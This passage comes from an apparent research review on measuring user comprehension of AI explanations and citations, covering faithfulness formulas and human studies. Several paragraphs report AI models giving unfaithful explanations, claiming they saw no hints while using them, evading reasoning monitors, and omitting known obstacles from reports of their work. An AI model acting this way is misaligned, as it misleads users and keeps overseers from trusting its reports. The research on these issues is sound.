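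Language models can also help measure how much information a text contains. If a model predicts an assistant's answers better with the explanation than with an irrelevant text of the same length, the explanation contains something useful. Mayne and colleagues used five predictor models in this way. If the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have been able to predict the answers without it or may have failed to use it.

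A lay reader may not extract that information, because a model processes all of a long reasoning summary, while a traveller who is packing may read two lines and misunderstand one. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human responses for every new application. This is practical when the effect in people is large. But a researcher can't check that a model reproduces a gain of two points without first measuring that gain in people, which takes the 9,200 predictions per phase that using a model was supposed to avoid.

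## How an unfaithful explanation distorts a comprehension score

A user can get a low score on a prediction test because the assistant's explanation was unfaithful, even if the user understood it. If the assistant states a rule that it doesn't follow, users who apply the rule will predict its next answers wrongly, and the better they have learned the rule, the lower they will score. To interpret a prediction score, a researcher has to know how well the explanation matches what the assistant does.

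### Four cases

The friend might ask, as a follow-up question, whether the 120 watt-hour power bank needs the airline's approval. A reader who understood the stated limit of 100 watt-hours will predict that the assistant answers "yes", and one who took the limit to be 150 will predict "no". The assistant may not apply the limit it stated when it answers the friend.

| | Assistant answers "yes", as its explanation implies | Assistant answers "no" |
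|---|---|---|
| Reader understood the rule and predicts "yes" | Correct | Wrong |
| Reader misread the rule and predicts "no" | Wrong | Correct |

If the assistant doesn't follow the rule it stated, a reader who understood the rule loses a mark and one who misread it gains a mark. The score sheet records only "correct" or "wrong", so it doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a misreading or from an explanation that doesn't match what the assistant does.

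### A simple model of the score

A formula can illustrate how large the distortion might be. It is a simplification, not an established measure. Suppose all the follow-ups are yes-or-no questions and the explanation implies an answer to each. Let $c$ be the chance that the reader draws the implied answer, and $f$ the chance that the model gives it. The reader predicts correctly if both happen or if neither does, so the expected accuracy is

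$$A = fc + (1-f)(1-c).$$

A reader who draws the implied answer 90% of the time, from an explanation that the model follows 60% of the time, scores 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. A reader who draws it 60% of the time, from an explanation that the model follows 90% of the time, also scores 0.58. The company should fix what the assistant tells people about its answers in the first case, and make the text easier to understand in the second.

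| | $f = 0.9$ | $f = 0.6$ | $f = 0.5$ | $f = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.6$ | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| $c = 0.9$ | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| $c = 1$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Even a perfect reader scores no more than $f$. When $f$ is 0.5, comprehension does not affect the score, and below that, better comprehension lowers it. In that case, a company that rewrote a confusing explanation could raise comprehension from 0.6 to 0.9, see accuracy fall from 48% to 42%, and go back to the confusing version.

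A researcher who knows $f$ can solve for comprehension:

$$c = \frac{A - (1-f)}{2f - 1}, \qquad f \neq 0.5.$$

This works well only if the model usually follows the explanation. At $f = 0.6$ the denominator is 0.2, so a one-percentage-point error in $A$ becomes a five-point error in $c$. With 700 independent predictions, an accuracy of 58% has a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points, which makes the interval for comprehension about ±18 points, even if $f$ is known exactly.

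The formula also assumes independence, meaning that the reader is equally likely to draw the implied answer whether or not the model will give it. Prior knowledge breaks this assumption. Someone who knows the airline's rules may notice that an explanation leads to an odd conclusion and predict the sensible answer instead. Suppose $f$ is 0.6, and she draws the implied answer 95% of the time when the model will give it, but only 82.5% of the time when it won't. She still draws the implied answer 90% of the time overall, but her accuracy is 0.57 + 0.07 = 0.64, so the formula puts her comprehension at 120%. An impossible score like this shows that readers are using something besides the explanation.

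Finally, many explanations don't imply an answer to every follow-up. In the study by Chen and colleagues of how precise GPT-4's explanations were, workers set aside about four in ten follow-ups for this reason, and GPT-4 gave the implied answer to roughly 80% of the rest. Imagine readers who understand 90% of what such explanations imply and toss a coin when nothing is implied. Their expected accuracy is

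$$0.6 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1) + 0.4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.64.$$

Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers scored 63.4% with explanations. Their follow-ups were different, so this score isn't an estimate of what the volunteers understood. But it shows that people can score that low even if they read the explanations very well.

### How well self-explanations predict a model's answers

How much this matters in practice depends on $f$. Mayne and colleagues measured a quantity close to $f$ for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, or what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dataset contained 1,000 pairs of an original question and a follow-up, and five language models made the predictions.

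Averaged over the datasets, every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. With the explanations, the predictors got 70% to 82% of answers right. If the predictors nearly always chose the answer an explanation implied, $f$ was in roughly that range, although their own knowledge must also have contributed to their accuracy.

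The normalized gain varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30% for one of them. In a smaller test with questions designed to reveal social bias, two models had gains of only 9% and 3%. A single faithfulness figure for a model would therefore be of little use to someone testing a travel assistant.

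Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models they list. Very small models had the highest rates, and the commercial models had rates between 5.8% and 8.8%. These rates may overstate the harm, because the definition in the paper's appendix includes cases where all five predictors were already wrong before reading the explanation.

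One of the clearest examples is a dilemma given to GPT-5.2. A car carrying four men can continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same mix of occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that "maintaining the current trajectory (when braking is unavailable) is generally preferred over swerving". It added that an autonomous system should not intentionally hit pedestrians when it could hit a barrier instead. In the follow-up, the women were in the car and the men were crossing. The explanation did not depend on gender, so a careful reader would predict that GPT-5.2 would choose to continue again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

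The model in this example gave a reason that didn't determine its choice, but explanations can also omit factors that did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation was mainly that she was an executive manager, and it didn't mention her race or marital status. When the researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced, the model predicted that she earned less, though the example doesn't show which change mattered. Across the income questions, changes in race, sex or age weren't linked to more misleading explanations, but changes in education and occupation were. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations mostly come from the models' trouble describing how they use relevant facts, rather than from hidden social bias.

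Chance could also explain some of the mismatches, because each model answered each question only once. Mayne and colleagues tested this by having two of the models answer repeatedly. Someone who always predicted the model's most common answer would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement for one model and 91% for the other. Predictors who saw the explanations achieved about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

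Some of the measured gain may not carry over to people. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly expected a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. People who don't tend to make this error would gain less from having it corrected.

For the Qwen models, whose raw reasoning is available, the explanations in the response improved predictions more than the reasoning did. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, so the useful parts of the reasoning may have been harder to find.

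### Influences that explanations leave out

Mayne and colleagues used ordinary questions that weren't designed to mislead the models. Earlier researchers often planted a cue in the question, such as a remark about which answer the user favours, to see whether it changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and Chen, Benton and colleagues did the same with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

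*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that cues in such experiments can systematically influence models that never mention them. Some reasoning models even wrote that they saw no hints while demonstrably using one. Reasoning models may still be an improvement. In a comparison described in *Lie to Me* (2026), three were substantially more faithful than models without separate reasoning, but the test used only one set of exam questions and only cues that encouraged the model to agree with the user. The paper also cites research that found unfaithful reasoning without any planted cue.

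These findings are compatible with the positive gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. An explanation that omits a cue can still help users predict answers to questions without the cue. It fails on questions where the cue matters, so $f$ depends on how many of these are in the test. A traveller who asks "A laptop is fine, surely?" might get a different answer from one who asks neutrally. The researcher won't detect this difference if every follow-up in the test is worded neutrally.

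Mayne and colleagues object that tests with planted cues only work if the cues sway the model, which happens less often as models improve. A newer model could pass by ignoring the cue, without being any better at explaining its answers. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

Researchers can also check an explanation without planting anything in the question. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to edit the input so that their own answer would reverse. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a software job, then changes the degree on the CV from biology to computer science. In a new conversation, it accepts the edited CV, so the explanation passes. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task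 and the type of explanation. On film-review sentiment, for instance, these edits were Llama 2's most faithful type of explanation, but Mistral's lists of important words were more faithful than its edits. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. The models they tested are now old, but a researcher would still have to repeat the check for each new model and task.

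The most recent reports from developers are mainly about whether automated monitors can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in this ability with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor, so they don't show how well the summary in ChatGPT explains an ordinary answer. A finding about the later GPT-6.2 models is closer to what users see. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that these models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A user who perfectly understood a model's report of its work would still not know about the obstacles it omitted.

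### Correct predictions from a false account

Even if $f$ is close to 1, the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose an assistant copies its answers from an aviation authority's list, which bans loose batteries from suitcases but allows devices with batteries inside. The assistant explains that loose batteries can short-circuit against keys or coins, while a device protects its battery. Readers could use this explanation to predict all its answers, because the authority drew up the list with short circuits in mind. But short circuits played no part in how the assistant answered. If the authority changed the list for some other reason, the assistant's answers would change too, and the explanation would no longer predict them.

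Researchers disagree about whether such an explanation counts as faithful. *Position* (2026), an argument for training models to be consistent with themselves, counts reasoning as faithful if it correctly implies how the model behaves on both the original question and a changed version. The short-circuit explanation passes that test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt based on Jacovi and Goldberg's older definition, which requires an explanation to represent the reasoning process. The prompt instructs the model not to state anything that isn't part of its true reasoning and not to leave out anything causally important, and the short-circuit explanation breaks both rules.

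Inferring how a model reasons from correct predictions assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, because a model's answers vary between runs and can change when a comma is removed from the question.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the gain depends on a model explaining itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This second model had no access to the original model's reasoning, so it could describe that reasoning only by coincidence.

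| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The replacements provided about nine tenths of the gain, so the predictors benefited mostly from information that any capable model could supply, such as which facts usually matter in a heart diagnosis.

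The models' own explanations were still reliably better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that an employee will leave soon. GPT-5.2 mainly cites her short time at the company, and Sonnet cites her low pay for her age and education. When the researchers changed the example to give her more time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors got both answers right when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

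But a model could have this advantage without observing its own reasoning. GPT-5.2 may generally treat new employees as likely to leave, both when it answers and when it explains. Its explanation would then predict its answers better than Sonnet's explanation would, even if GPT-5.2 had no record of how it reached this particular answer. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that if a model imitates people well enough in both its answers and its explanations, the two can be consistent without drawing on any information about the model itself.

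### Trust in deliberately false explanations

If people could detect unfaithful explanations, they might disregard them and avoid being misled in their predictions. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Why Would You Suggest That?* They asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines. The participants saw suggestions in 11 styles. Some came without reasons, some with the model's reasons before or after the headline, and some with false reasons that the researchers had told the model to make up.

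Participants first rated each response separately, from 1 to 5, on whether it made sense, whether it helped them decide and whether they trusted the assistant. The style of explanation did not significantly affect any of these ratings. Trust averaged close to 4, even when the explanation was deliberately false. But when the same people compared responses side by side, they ranked those with false explanations below those with ordinary ones.

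Users of a deployed assistant normally see one answer at a time, so the separate ratings better indicate how they would react. But those ratings don't establish that people trusted true and false explanations equally, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance.

The rankings don't show that people can recognise unfaithfulness either. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's reasoning but didn't verify it, and they don't report matching the ordinary and unfaithful explanations for fluency or quality. A model that has to invent a false reason for a headline may produce a strange one, and people could rank it lower for being strange. The study measured trust rather than comprehension, because participants didn't answer questions about the explanations or predict further headlines.

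### Measuring the reader and the explanation separately

A researcher can separate these effects by collecting four things for each follow-up question:

- what the explanation implies, according to several judges who haven't seen the assistant's answer to the follow-up, and who can also say that it implies nothing
- what the reader thinks the explanation implies
- what the reader expects the assistant to answer
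- what the assistant does answer, over several runs and with slightly different wordings

Comparing the reader's interpretation with the judges' measures $c$ directly, and comparing the assistant's answers with the judges' interpretation gives $f$. Prediction accuracy is then a third result, and nobody has to work backwards from it using a formula with doubtful assumptions. Of the two readers who both scored 58%, one would have 90% for comprehension and 60% for the explanation's fit, and the other would have the reverse.

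By asking for both an interpretation and a prediction, researchers can also identify users who understand the explanation but don't rely on it, which neither question would show alone. For example, a user may say that the explanation implies "no" for a laptop but still expect the assistant to answer "yes". Some users should interpret first and others should predict first, because someone who has just said what the explanation implies may feel obliged to predict the same answer.

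A high $f$ doesn't establish that the explanation describes the process that produced the answer. A researcher who wants to claim that it does needs more evidence, for example from planted cues or, if the raw reasoning can be edited, from deletions like those of Levy and colleagues.

The test itself also needs checking, using explanations the researcher knows to be faithful or unfaithful. This is hard to know for a language model, but easy for a system that follows a rule the researcher wrote. Suppose a travel assistant for an invented airline follows a rule that bans loose batteries from suitcases but allows devices with batteries inside. One group of readers gets an explanation that states this rule, and another gets one that falsely says every lithium battery has to go in the cabin. Under both rules, a power bank can't go in a suitcase, so neither explanation looks wrong at first.

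The explanations should be of similar length, vocabulary and tone. A separate group of people, who don't know which rule is real, can rate how fluent and convincing they are, and the researcher can keep the pairs with similar ratings. Without this matching, a difference between the groups could come from the writing. The table shows what to expect if readers understand 90% of either text and the two rules agree on 40% of the follow-ups. (The figures are invented.)

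| | Real rule | False rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the text | 90% | 90% |
| Assistant's answers that match the explanation | 100% | 40% |
| Expected prediction accuracy | 90% | 42% |

If prediction accuracy is about the same in both groups, people probably aren't using the explanations. If text comprehension differs, the matching has failed or one rule is harder to understand. The researcher should also ask both groups how well they understand the assistant. If those who learned the false rule rate their understanding just as highly, their ratings reflect the text and not the system it describes.

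For a deployed assistant, the nearest equivalent is to give some people another model's explanation of the same answer, again matched for fluency. The difference between the groups may be small, since Mayne and colleagues' predictors kept nine tenths of the gain when given replacement explanations.

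## Whether fluent explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones

Outside a study, nobody checks whether a traveller understands that the risk of fire in the hold is the reason to move a power bank from her suitcase to her cabin bag. A company could record whether users follow such advice, but a rise in acceptance wouldn't reliably show that they understand the explanations. People also accept answers because the text is fluent or because they already believed what it says. Someone who understands an explanation well may reject the answer because she has found a mistake in the explanation.

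### Right answers with wrong reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, tested what happens when an assistant gives right answers for wrong reasons. They had 160 people identify the style of buildings in photographs as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. The other three got correct advice from GPT-4o, one with no explanation, one with a correct explanation and one with an incorrect explanation that described features of another style. Everyone then classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

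| Support | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, without support | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who read incorrect explanations described the styles worse than people who got the advice with no explanation, a difference that was just statistically significant. Someone looking only at their acceptance rate would have seen little wrong, because they still followed the advice most of the time.

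Spitzer and colleagues also claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 63.3% and 72.5% was not significant, and the group given incorrect explanations did about as well as the group given only advice. The group given incorrect explanations also scored 11 points higher than on a test at the start, presumably because they had seen twelve correctly labelled buildings, even though the explanations were wrong.

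The advice was never wrong, so the study can't show whether people would have rejected wrong advice. Testing that requires both right and wrong answers.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Discrimination is how well users tell an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers can measure it by comparing $R$, the share of right answers that users accept, with $W$, the share of wrong answers that they accept. An explanation that raises both by the same amount has made users more willing to accept answers without improving their discrimination.

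The false trust rate combines the two. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-q)W}{qR + (1-q)W},$$

where $q$ is the share of the assistant's answers that are right. This is easy to interpret, but it depends heavily on $q$. A user who accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a false trust rate of 37% if half of the answers are right, and 3% if 95% of them are. False trust rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

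Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a measure that doesn't depend on $q$. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of how plausible it is, and that she accepts the answer if the impression is above her personal threshold. The impressions vary along a bell curve for right answers and along another, equally wide, for wrong answers. The measure d-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

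$$d' = z(R) - z(W)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A $d'$ of 0 means that the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The average of the two positions measures her readiness to accept:

$$\text{readiness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R) + z(W)\right]$$

(Researchers usually reverse the sign of this and call it the criterion.) The table shows three invented readers of an assistant that is right half the time.

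| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | $d'$ | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 69% | 31% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Dan | 84% | 50% | 37% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Eve | 84% | 69% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Carla and Dan are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Dan needs less convincing to accept an answer. Dan and Eve accept right answers equally often, but Eve is much worse at spotting errors. A company that measured only how often users accept right answers would miss that difference.

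Good discrimination doesn't establish understanding either, since people can catch errors without following the explanation, as in the food task.

### Five ways to present a hard science answer

Palod and colleagues wanted to know which explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian entrance exam for engineering students. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each mistake. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

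- the answer only
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which a third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation by the same model, giving reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from only the problem and R1's answer, so they contained no information about how R1 had reached that answer. It was instructed to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong. Yet readers said in 83.0% of responses that these explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for the actual traces.

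Helpfulness ratings were also related to people's verdicts on the answers. Readers who found a reasoning trace helpful judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. Those who found it unhelpful judged the answer correct only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. But participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

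### Do only two-sided explanations help?

The acceptance rates reported by Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | $d'$ | Readiness |
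|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. If they had only persuaded people, both rates would have risen. Traces also had a slightly higher $d'$ than two-sided explanations.

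The paper also says two-sided explanations were the only kind with which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But the same was true of summaries, to a lesser degree. The paper claims that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, although the rate of false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

The samples are too small to rank the five conditions. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval around each $d'$ would be about ±0.36. The gain from traces over the answer alone would be 0.42 ± 0.51, so even this gain could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone.

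Palod and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and the answer alone (p = .032), using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and problems. In their simpler comparison, the difference was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0. In the model, accuracy was practically equal for traces and two-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference), so evidence that one helps is about equally good evidence that the other does.

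Two-sided explanations may still have an advantage because they didn't make people more likely to accept an answer. In the same statistical model, one-sided explanations led people to accept significantly more wrong answers than two-sided ones did. Someone who stands to lose a lot from a wrong answer might therefore prefer to see both sides.

For an assistant that is nearly always right, the balance changes. Suppose 95% of its answers are right and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Readers of traces would then judge about 74% of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations about 67%, because the second group would reject more right answers. (Real users would presumably learn to accept more from such an assistant.)

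The study also gives some evidence that explanations help people who cannot solve a problem themselves. On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 58.9% with traces, 57.0% with summaries, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 51.2% with one-sided ones. Participants who said they knew the solution at once did best with the answer only (80.0%), although few responses fell into that group.

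### Length and expressed uncertainty

Part of the problem may be that explanations don't convey the model's own confidence in its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Users normally never see these probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

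Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People scored 0.59 to 0.60, and the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

If the bell-curve assumptions hold, we can convert these scores with $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$, which gives roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The human figures are close to those for summaries and one-sided explanations in the study of science problems, though the tasks were quite different. The models had much better information about which answers were unreliable than readers could get from the text.

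In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations of three lengths, from a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" to paragraphs, which were about 100 words long for two of the models. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data favoured "no difference" by about four to one.

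Both scores are low partly because the explanations said "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" regardless of the model's actual confidence, so the wording was often misleading. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the effect of explanation length but a poor guide to how people judge ordinary answers.

Steyvers and colleagues also looked separately at the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the default explanations had been, and their confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy. This is good evidence that a short, accurate statement of confidence can help users judge answers when a long explanation doesn't, although it comes from selecting data afterwards and not from a new experiment.

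People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this didn't lead to better decisions. Those who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, with the model's help, were no more accurate when the wording was honest. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning is more useful to the traveller, who can look up the airline's rule.

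### The errors that readers notice

A faulty explanation can help users reject a wrong answer, but only if they notice the fault. To find out which faults people notice, Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) planted errors in step-by-step reasoning about everyday moral situations. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

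In the last column, $d'$ measures how well people detected errors in the reasoning, rather than wrong answers. The false-alarm rate is 15.5%, the share of error-free explanations that people flagged.

| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | – |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

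Missing steps are the hardest to notice because readers have nothing on the page to point to. The power-bank argument would have this fault if it went straight from "lithium batteries can catch fire" to "so it has to go in the cabin". Many readers would supply the step about the crew without realising it. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, readers might also reasonably think the step too obvious to mention, so those who don't flag it aren't always being inattentive. Missing steps were also the most common fault GPT-5.2 found when the researchers had it check reasoning from six models. They appeared in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts.

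People who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who read error-free reasoning (3.23), while those who flagged one trusted it much less (1.99). But whether someone flagged an error was not randomly assigned, so noticing it may not have caused the lower trust. Someone who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for a mistake.

Park and colleagues also found that a confident tone reduced error detection. People flagged an error in 50.4% of explanations when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These rates appear to include error-free explanations, because they average 46%, which is close to the 48% that people flagged across all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for the three kinds with errors. If so, part of the drop could be because people were less willing to flag anything, and the averages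 don't show how much worse they became at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

### Explanations with contradictions and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found that people accepted wrong answers to factual questions less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions had arisen by chance in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions could have contributed to the difference.

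The 308 participants in the main experiment saw right and wrong answers with an explanation, with links to sources, with both and with neither. We can calculate $d'$ from the acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues report.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
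| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative $d'$ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The important result is how the explanation or the sources changed $d'$.

Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. People got slightly better at telling them apart, but the improvement could easily be chance. They rated the quality of the justification almost the same for wrong answers (5.51 out of 7) as for right ones (5.52). Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When answers came without sources, the share who said they would ask one about a wrong answer fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

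Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant. The links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information, so participants who opened them had a good chance of finding the right answer. But when a wrong answer came with both sources and an explanation, participants accepted it 76.9% of the time, almost as often as when it came with neither.

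## Testing what users take from cited sources

Kim and colleagues' participants judged answers somewhat better with links than without, but this doesn't show what they thought the links meant. A traveller who sees a link to an aviation authority's page after "it has to go in the cabin" may conclude that the page says so and that the assistant got its answer there. Either conclusion can be wrong, and she could check only the first by opening the page.

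### Citation correctness and citation faithfulness

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model fetched and that causally influenced the statement.

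Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that supports this. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model got the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text whether or not the citation is faithful. The model might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be incorrect as well as unfaithful.

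To see whether a model picks citations by matching words in this way, they used Command-R+, which the company Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered real Google questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short statement from each answer, often just a name such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they had the model answer again. When it repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

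The paper's abstract turns this into the misleading claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% comes from passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. A name added to a passage doesn't normally support anything, so many of these citations were probably incorrect too. The experiment shows that one model can choose citations by matching words, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary, correct citation is unfaithful.

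A cruder check is whether the system opened the page at all. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that, across several sets of questions, OpenAI's Luna opened 9–19% of the links it cited and Sol opened 16–30%, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened no more than 3.5%. The models cited mostly from search results. An extract in the search results can still influence an answer, so an unopened page doesn't prove that the citation is unfaithful. But a user who assumes that the assistant read the page will often be wrong.

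In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Several took sources as evidence that the system had gathered information. One said that "with the link it makes it seem like they actually went in" and did research.

### Do people prefer answers with better citations?

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) ran an early audit of citation correctness. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Trained annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer was, then checked it against the cited pages.

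| Search engine | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
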